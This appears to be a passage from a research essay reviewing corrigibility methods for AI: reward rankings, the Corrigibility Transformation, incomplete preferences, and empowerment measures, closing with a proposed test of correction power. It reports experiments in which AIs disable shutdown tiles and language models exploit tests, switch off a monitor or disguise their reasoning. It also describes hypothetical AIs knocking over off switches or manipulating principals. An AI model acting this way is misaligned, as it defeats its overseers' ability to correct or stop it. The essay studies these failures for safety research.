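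The weighted sum is still a single number, although Nayebi proves that no single reward summed over time can satisfy all five desiderata. He argues that the gaps between the weights avoid this problem, and they do stop the task from outweighing safety. But his impossibility result also involves an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. The multi-step theorem assumes a limit on rewards that such a constant would generally exceed, so it doesn't cover an AI that can tamper with its reward in this way. The workshop version adds an auxiliary goal that penalizes changes to the AI's values, but a large enough reward would outweigh the penalty.

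The workshop version presents these results as a guide to what developers should estimate, not as a "turn-key solution for current LLMs". The main idea, that success at the task can never outweigh disobedience, holds despite the weak bounds.

### Building acceptance into another goal

*Corrigibility Transformation* keeps the designer's original goal and changes how the AI scores its actions. Two simpler changes fail in the paper's main example, in which an AI walks to a target and must cross a tile that may send it a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables the tile. If the designer penalizes refusing a request, the AI detours to press the button. If she rewards accepting one, the AI crosses the tile repeatedly until it receives a request.

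The transformation has three parts:

1. The AI gets a free way to reject requests, so each action comes in an accepting version and a rejecting version. It no longer has a reason to spend effort on blocking requests.
2. The AI predicts how much reward each action would earn in the long run under the original goal if it rejected all requests. This prediction becomes its score for both versions of the action.
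3. The accepting version earns a small bonus.

The AI maximizes only its present score. It can still plan ahead, because the score is a prediction about the long run, but what it will pursue later adds nothing to that score.

Suppose the target is worth 32, each step multiplies that value by 0.95, and the tile sends a request 90% of the time. The direct route takes 10 steps and the detour takes 14. The bonus is 8.

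| What the AI does | Value under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Goes directly and rejects requests | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Goes directly and accepts requests | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Presses the button first and would reject requests | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Presses the button first and would accept requests | 15.6 | 23.6 |

Under the original goal, the AI goes directly and refuses to shut down. After the transformation, it takes the same route and accepts.

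This avoids one fault of utility indifference, which led an AI to build an arm that pressed its shutdown button when a coin came up tails. A transformed AI evaluates its choices as if the button were pressed and it carried on anyway, so it would still receive nothing on tails and has no reason to build the arm.

The paper proves that transforming a goal makes it corrigible without reducing performance before the first request, and that no other corrigible goal does better by the original standard. The proof requires that the original goal not value its own survival for its own sake. The claim about performance also requires that two AIs that take the same action bring about the same results even if their goals differ, which may not hold if people treat a corrigible AI differently. According to the paper, such differences should help, since people will probably cooperate more with an AI they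 can correct.

Blocking a request must also lower the AI's score. Otherwise the AI is indifferent to blocking and will do it if it helps with the task. Suppose the off switch is on the direct route, so the AI can either knock it over or take one more step to walk around it. Knocking it over scores 27.2 and walking around it scores 26.2, so the AI knocks it over.

The main objection to the transformation is that it removes the AI's reason to attack the off switch but gives it no reason to protect the switch. The paper acknowledges that an AI might prevent its own shutdown as a side effect, and suggests adding incentives for caution, such as attainable utility preservation. But that method hardly penalizes knocking over a switch that nobody is about to press.

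To cover successor systems, the designer also lets the AI reject updates to any agent it creates, as well as to itself, and adds a penalty for creating agents that don't accept correction. The penalty must be larger than anything the AI could gain by creating such an agent, and the designer must be able to list the actions that create one. The paper suggests that the act of training a neural network on an incorrigible goal could stand in for this list in the short term, but this substitute would miss many of the helpers that Armstrong describes.

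The AI receives its score when it selects an action, before carrying it out, so changing its goal or predictions afterwards can't raise that score. The paper also proves that if an AI has a rich enough set of actions, people can interrupt it midway without affecting its choices only if its reward depends on the situation and the chosen action, not the result.

### Three experiments

The first experiment used a small gridworld with two shutdown tiles, only one of which was an authorized channel for requests. The AI could disable each tile by pressing its button, and was meant to disable only the unauthorized one. Over 64 training runs, AIs with the transformed goal accepted authorized shutdown in 89% of tests when both tiles were active and in 92% when only the authorized one was. The maximum was about 90%, because that was how often the tile sent a request. AIs trained in the other four ways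 accepted authorized shutdown less than 10% of the time. One of those four groups could not refuse requests, but its AIs disabled the authorized tile in 63% and 80% of tests.

In the second experiment, an AI collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make it collect only ripe fruit. AIs with the transformed goal accepted the update 95% to 98% of the time, depending on how much fruit there was, while ordinary AIs accepted it about 5% of the time. A large fixed reward for accepting worked nearly as well where fruit was plentiful, at 96%, but only 74% of AIs' decisions were to accept where it was scarce. AIs that couldn't refuse the update learned to avoid the supervised fruit.

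The third experiment applied the idea to three language models through their instructions alone. Each model received 64 programming tasks that it could pass only by exploiting the tests. A second model monitored its reasoning, and the instructions warned that it would be shut down if the monitor caught it. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Result | Original goal, monitor always on | Original goal, able to disable the monitor | Transformed goal, able to disable the monitor |
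|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise its reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The drop from 73% to 1% is large, but it is weak evidence for the transformation. The instructions expressed the transformed goal by telling the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it, so a model that simply followed instructions would produce the same result. The gridworld results are better evidence because those AIs learned from rewards, though in tiny environments. According to the paper, the behaviour should be more robust if developers apply the transformation during training, but this wasn't tested on language models.

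### Incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley's approach changes which outcomes the AI compares. The AI's preferences are incomplete because it prefers one history to another only when both are the same length.

Suppose the AI will run for one day if the principal presses the button and for two if she doesn't. If it leaves the button alone, it earns 4 in the one-day case and 10 in the two-day case. Blocking the button makes the second day much more likely but reduces the AI's earnings by 1 in each case, to 3 or 9. An ordinary maximizer might accept that loss and block the button. Thornley's AI compares only histories of the same length, finds blocking worse in both cases, and leaves the button alone.

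*Corrigibility Transformation* objects that Thornley's method can reduce performance, and that the AI treats even a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as though survival were guaranteed. After the command, the AI might spend its remaining time preparing for a second day that it has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching. The method addresses the AI's incentive to give something up to run for longer, but an AI that doesn't resist shutdown may still plan badly for it.

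### Training a disposition

Developers can also train an AI on examples of corrigible behaviour without giving it a formula to maximize. Harms prefers this for now. He considers corrigibility much simpler than human values and less philosophically disputed, so there is less information that training must convey perfectly.

He also thinks people are more likely to recover from a near miss. If an AI has learned most of what corrigibility involves and starts to plan against its principal, another part of its reasoning might notice, leave a note for the developers and shut the system down. People get no such chance to recover if the AI maximizes a nearly correct formula, as the garden example showed.

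Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes the disposition it wants them to have. The January 2026 version puts being "broadly safe" first, which mainly means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. Anthropic is mostly asking for restraint here. Claude may object openly and decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist correction by deception, sabotage or escape. Anthropic also asks for some active help, such as reporting dangerous behaviour by AI systems, but it doesn't ask Claude to maximize people's power to correct it.

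The approach in Claude's constitution is closer to a constraint than to the single goal that Harms and Potham propose. It also differs from Nayebi's ranking, because it asks Claude to weigh its priorities with overall judgement instead of applying them in strict order. Harms's warning about balancing corrigibility against other goals explicitly includes constitutions. Experiments are needed to find out whether the balance holds in a particular model.

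### Whether approximate corrigibility improves itself

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that developers don't need to get corrigibility exactly right at first, because a roughly corrigible AI will help people find and correct its remaining faults. Each version should therefore be more corrigible than the last. He compares the target to a broad basin, in which a ball that lands anywhere rolls towards the bottom.

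Harms relied on this idea in 2024, but by 2025 he thought it made the plan look easier than it is. One doubt is that the basin picture places AIs near each other if they behave almost equally corrigibly, but developers change an AI by adjusting its parameters or redesigning it, and a small change of that kind can have a large effect on behaviour. Two AIs that behave almost alike may also need very different internal designs. If no neural network could be perfectly corrigible but some came close, the best of them would seem to be near the bottom of the basin, yet the last improvement would require an almost entirely new kind of mind. Harms had also expected developers to make large changes between versions, any of which could move the AI out of the basin.

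His other doubt is that the signs of trouble may disappear before the trouble does. A mechanic can adjust a grinding engine until the noise stops, but the fault may still be there. People would find that out by using the engine, whereas the first real use of a very capable AI could cause the catastrophe that the tests were supposed to prevent.

Suppose an AI has 100 flaws, 90 of which show up in tests, and each round of correction removes 80% of the visible flaws that remain. After three rounds, fewer than one visible flaw is left on average, so the AI looks almost perfect, but it still has the other 10 flaws. More rounds won't help, because neither the developers nor a cooperative AI can correct flaws they don't notice.

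Harms still considers corrigibility the most promising target. He thinks repeated testing could work if developers also had a good theory of how minds work, which would predict what will change when an AI leaves the laboratory and which flaws that change is likely to expose. He doesn't think anyone has such a theory, and without one he expects developers to produce systems that look safer with every round of testing but may not be.

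## Estimating the measure in trained systems

Using any of these formulas on a real system, as a goal, a limit or a check on training, requires estimating the formula's inputs. In the worked examples so far, these inputs were given. Heitzig and Potham's metric needs all four of the following, and most other measures need at least two.

- A world model predicts what will follow from each action.
- A behaviour model predicts what a person would do if she had a given goal.
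- A goal set lists what she might want. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving it from what large language models have learned about people in general, which wouldn't require data about any particular person.
- A counterfactual describes what would have happened if she, or the AI, had acted differently.

Records contain only what the principal did, so it is especially hard to learn from them what would have happened if she had acted differently. If she presses "stop" once in 1,000 decisions, a log of 10,000 decisions holds about ten examples of what happens next. The log can also mislead. Suppose dark clouds appear on half of all days, it always rains on those days and only on those days, and she takes in the washing whenever she sees the clouds. An AI that can't see the clouds would find that her action predicts the weather perfectly and credit her with 1 bit of power over the rain.

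Exact calculation is possible only in very small worlds. On the open grid described earlier, an agent could reach 841 squares in 20 steps, using any of 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) sequences of moves. A designer who removed loops by recording the full history would have to handle every sequence. The number of possible goals grows even faster, since 20 states already form over a million sets. In text, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible passages of 100 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000.

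### Learning to increase human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025) replace exact calculation with trial and error, in two phases. In the first, the AI learns how a person would act under each goal she might have, assuming she expects the AI to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out doing. In the second, the AI keeps this behaviour model fixed and simulates people pursuing randomly drawn goals. It learns from these simulations how likely people are to succeed, how much power that gives them, and which of its own actions lead to more power for them.

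The first phase is expected to settle on an answer reliably, but the second is less certain to. In the second phase, the AI's actions and people's capabilities depend on each other, so an error in estimating one can spread to the other.

Even the behaviour model may have more than one solution when the world contains loops. In an example from the paper's supplement, a person can stay in a good state, which gives her a reward of 1 per step, or leave it forever. She makes fewer mistakes when they would lose her more reward. The longer she expects to remain in the good state, the more she values staying and the more care she takes not to leave by mistake. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a rationality parameter of 0.2, the equations have three solutions, in which she stays with a probability of 63%, 93% or almost 100% at each step. On average, she would leave after about 3 steps, after about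 15, or practically never, and the AI has no obvious way to tell which solution is right.

The experiment used a small gridworld with one robot and one simulated human behind a locked door. The human wanted to reach a particular square, but the robot didn't know which, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

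The reward explains each of these steps. With one person and the paper's settings, the robot receives −X^(−1.1) at every step, where X is roughly the number of squares she can reach. Suppose she can reach 4 squares with the door locked and 12 with it open. The robot receives −0.22 per step while the door is locked and −0.07 once it is open. If the robot stands in the doorway, it blocks her and she can again reach only 4 squares, so it steps aside.

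Heitzig and Potham present this experiment as a proof of concept, and it shows that the two phases can work together in a tiny world. It doesn't show that their metric is better than its rivals, because opening the door would also raise channel-capacity empowerment and the paper reports no baseline. The robot learned to increase the human's general power, but she had no button and gave no orders, so the experiment couldn't test whether she could correct the robot. The paper also describes a neural-network version for larger worlds but gives no results for it.

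### Learning influence from experience

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, do without a separate behaviour model or goal set. They estimate how much a person's actions affect the future directly from what happens when she acts. Their measure, *effective empowerment*, builds on

I(a ; s⁺ | s),

where s is the present state, a is the person's action and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The AI tries to maximize the discounted sum of this quantity over time.

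The method trains two predictors. The first takes the present state, the AI's action, the person's action and several possible futures, and learns to pick the future that actually followed. The second does the same without the person's action. The gap between their scores for the real future measures how much her action helped to predict it. With the working tea and coffee buttons, for example, knowing which button she pressed raises the probability of the right drink from 1/2 to 1, a gain of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The AI receives the estimated gap as its reward.

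Effective empowerment is much easier to estimate than channel-capacity empowerment because it considers only what a person actually does, rather than everything she could do. But this is a serious drawback for corrigibility. Suppose that "stop" and "continue" always work. If the principal presses each half the time, her effective empowerment is 1 bit. If she presses "stop" one time in ten, it is 0.47 bits, and if she presses it one time in a thousand, it is 0.011 bits. An AI that maximized effective empowerment would give up a rarely used off switch for almost any other increase in it. If she pressed "stop" only when the AI visibly misbehaved, and always did so then, the present state would already reveal her choice, and the switch would add nothing to her effective empowerment. The AI would also gain by making her less predictable, as it did when Harms's formula drew the principal's possible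 values from the AI's own beliefs.

Myers and colleagues connect their measure to what people want. They prove that, over a long enough horizon, a person's average reward is at least (e/β)√E, where E is her effective empowerment, β is how reliably she chooses better actions and e is about 2.718. But the average is over a wide range of randomly drawn goals, so the bound doesn't guarantee her any particular reward for the goal she actually has. The bound also weakens as she becomes more reliable, because β is in the denominator.

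They tested the method with simulated people in two settings. In a gridworld, the assistant could move blocks out of a person's way. With two blocks, it did about as well as an earlier empowerment method, which estimates a person's options from how widely her position would vary after random moves. With more blocks, up to ten, it did significantly better, and the earlier method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The other setting was Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where a program that imitates players took the human's part. The table gives the average score in three kitchens.

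| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring what the human wants | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In every kitchen, the random assistant did about as well as the two rival methods or better, so beating those methods means little. The gain over random behaviour, between 21% and 40%, is more informative.

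In one game, the assistant waited until the human put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues describe this as following the human's lead. This behavior is the closest their experiments come to obedience, but they didn't test whether the assistant would change pots if the human changed her mind. They trained the assistant on a form of general power and measured the game score.

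The paper also warns that an AI able to restrict its own observations might exploit the measure. Because the estimate depends on what the AI can see, the AI might raise the score by not observing whatever the person doesn't control.

### Estimating influence from text

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, adapt the method to text, although they measure the AI's influence over its surroundings, not a person's influence. Many sentences can describe the same situation, so a method that simply counts outcomes treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. To avoid this, Song and colleagues first convert each passage into a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings, and then apply the pair of predictors to those numbers.

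The estimates were checked in a gridworld and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where the right answer could be calculated. When the descriptions varied in wording, the estimates were typically off by 0.05 bits in the gridworld and 0.13 bits in the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 bits for simple counting.

They then estimated the influence of four language models on simulated websites. On three of the four sites, models with more influence also earned more reward on their tasks, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth site showed no clear relationship. Across all four sites combined, the correlation was only 0.39.

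Two of the failures could also inflate estimates of a principal's power made in the same way. In 40% of its runs on one site, a model left the test environment for the real internet, where it visited many irrelevant pages and so appeared more influential. In a test of customer service for a shop, smaller models invented invalid commands, and the method counted the varied error messages as influence. An AI could similarly give its principal a high score by responding to each of her orders with a different useless action. If she could choose from 100 orders and the AI failed at each in a different way, she would seem to have up to 6.6 bits of power.

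The estimate may be more useful for monitoring an AI than for training one. In another experiment, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a short memory, logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09 (the negative value comes from the approximation). The estimator had no prior information that logging in was important. Song and colleagues suggest that it could therefore flag moments when an AI gains access to more than its operators intended. The estimate wouldn't show whether the principal had asked for that access, so someone would have to check the flagged moments against her instructions.

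### Training a coding assistant

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) use a much cruder estimate that needs only a collection of finished text. Their example of the problem is a coding assistant that writes a long block of code, makes one wrong assumption in the middle, and leaves the programmer to find it. They want an assistant that instead finishes the obvious part and stops where the programmer has a real choice.

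One training method rests on the argument that a person's next word can't carry more information about the rest of the text than the word's own entropy. If a language model can easily predict the word, writing it gives her little influence, so the assistant may as well write it for her. The method cuts a program at a random point, finds the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to produce exactly that continuation.

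Suppose the next four pieces of a program have probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 0.9 and 0.6. The running product is 0.95, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.50. With a threshold of 0.80, the value used in the simulations, the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

The researchers trained three assistants on solutions that Google's Gemma 3 27B had written for 4,138 programming problems. In the main evaluation, another copy of Gemma played the programmer. It worked through 554 new problems, accepting or rejecting each of the assistant's suggestions and then adding some code. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test.

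| Assistant | Trained to empower | Best other version of the same assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

The other versions included untrained assistants and assistants trained to write a fixed number of word fragments. When a larger Llama model played the programmer, the gains were proportionally smaller for all three assistants. For Qwen3 8B, the success rates were 21.8% and 19.8%, a difference within the margin of error. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the published pass rates give an average improvement of at most 117% over any of those baselines. None of the comparisons includes the simulated programmer working alone, so they don't show how much an assistant helped.

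Ellis and colleagues also ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person attempted one of two problems alone, and then with each of two assistants in random order. One was the assistant trained to empower, and the other was an untrained assistant that could write at most 20 tokens at a time.

| Result | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
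| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 44 | 82 |

People may have liked the trained assistant only because it made fewer and shorter suggestions. An assistant trained to make suggestions of the same length at random points would have been a better comparison. The study also used a threshold of about 6%, far lower than in the simulations, so the assistant could continue well beyond what it could predict with confidence.

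The training target was a rough upper limit on the influence of a person's next word, and the experiments measured whether the code worked and whether users were satisfied. Neither the target nor the experiments measured a person's power to correct the AI. The simulated programmer couldn't change code she had already accepted. The human participants could delete accepted code, but deleting an AI's output doesn't change what the AI does next.

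This method might reduce correction power if applied to an AI agent. Ellis and colleagues suggest that an agent could work out when a person would predictably take an action and take it for her. Suppose a principal approves 99% of the requests her AI makes, and whether she refuses one doesn't depend on the others. With a threshold of 0.80, the AI would learn to supply 22 approvals in a row, since the probability that she would have given them all is 0.99²², just above the threshold. There is about a 20% chance that she would have refused at least one of the requests, and by approving them for her, the AI would remove her only opportunity to do so.

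### A direct test of correction power

None of these experiments tests Potham and Harms's proposal to train a model with corrigibility as its only goal. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Harms said that almost no empirical work had followed it. The experiments in *Corrigibility Transformation* counted how often AIs accepted shutdown, but didn't measure how much control a principal keeps over a long task once the AI has made progress on it.

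To test a principal's power to correct an AI, a tester could change the principal's instruction after the AI has started to act, and measure how much of its remaining behaviour changes. The tester lets the AI work on a task, then saves the complete situation, including the AI's memory and every program it has started. She makes many copies and gives each one a randomly chosen instruction, such as "continue", "stop", "undo the last change" or "do this other task instead". Choosing at random ensures that the instruction doesn't depend on something she noticed about the situation. Someone who doesn't know which instruction each copy received then classifies what it did.

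The tester needs two numbers from the results. The mutual information between instruction and behaviour shows whether her instructions affect what the AI does, and the obedience rate shows how often the AI does what she says. The table gives both for four hypothetical AIs. Half the copies of each AI receive "stop" and half receive "continue".

| AI | Stops when told to stop | Stops when told to continue | Influence of the instruction | Obedience rate |
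|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually obeys | 95% | 5% | 0.71 bits | 95% |
| Ignores half the requests to stop | 50% | 0% | 0.31 bits | 75% |
| Does the opposite | 5% | 95% | 0.71 bits | 5% |
| Always continues | 0% | 0% | 0 bits | 50% |

We can't distinguish the first AI from the third by measuring only influence. Nothing the principal says affects the last AI, but it looks half corrigible if we measure only obedience.

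Simply counting the steps that differ between two copies would overstate her influence, because language models generate text partly at random and even two copies with the same instruction will differ. Small samples also inflate the estimate. With 10 instructions, 10 kinds of behaviour and 100 copies, an AI that ignored every instruction would appear to give her more than half a bit of influence. With 1,000 copies, the figure falls to about 0.06. The tester can find the score that chance would produce by shuffling the instructions among the results and recalculating.

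The evaluator should repeat the test at several points in the task. If the score is 0.71 bits after a tenth of the work and 0.31 bits after nine tenths, the AI has become harder to correct during the task. To find out why, she can run a simple program that always obeys from the same saved state. If that program can stop everything, the AI was able to stop but unwilling to. If it can't, the AI had already done something that made stopping impossible, such as starting a helper that has no off switch. The classification therefore has to cover everything the AI has started, as well as its own actions.

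The test should score the AI's behaviour rather than its effects on the world. Once an AI has built the house its principal chose, no instruction can restore the empty plot, but the AI can still stop, take on other work or accept an update. It then loses no points for helping her carry out a choice that can't be undone.

Random instructions can't reveal manipulation, because the AI has no chance to influence which ones the tester chooses. Detecting it requires a separate experiment with people. The tester privately gives each participant a reason to want the AI to continue or stop, lets her talk to the AI, and then records which instruction she gives. If participants with a reason to stop the AI tell it to stop less often after talking to it than after reading a neutral account of its progress, it may have manipulated them. It may instead have given them relevant information, so someone would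 have to read the conversations to find out which happened.

To judge a training method, developers would run both experiments on the trained AI and on an untrained copy, using the same tasks. For a coding assistant, they could change the specification halfway through a program and count how many later suggestions follow the new version. An assistant trained as Ellis and colleagues propose might do badly because it has learned to produce likely continuations of the existing code, which still follows the old specification. The same training could still raise its success rate on ordinary problems.
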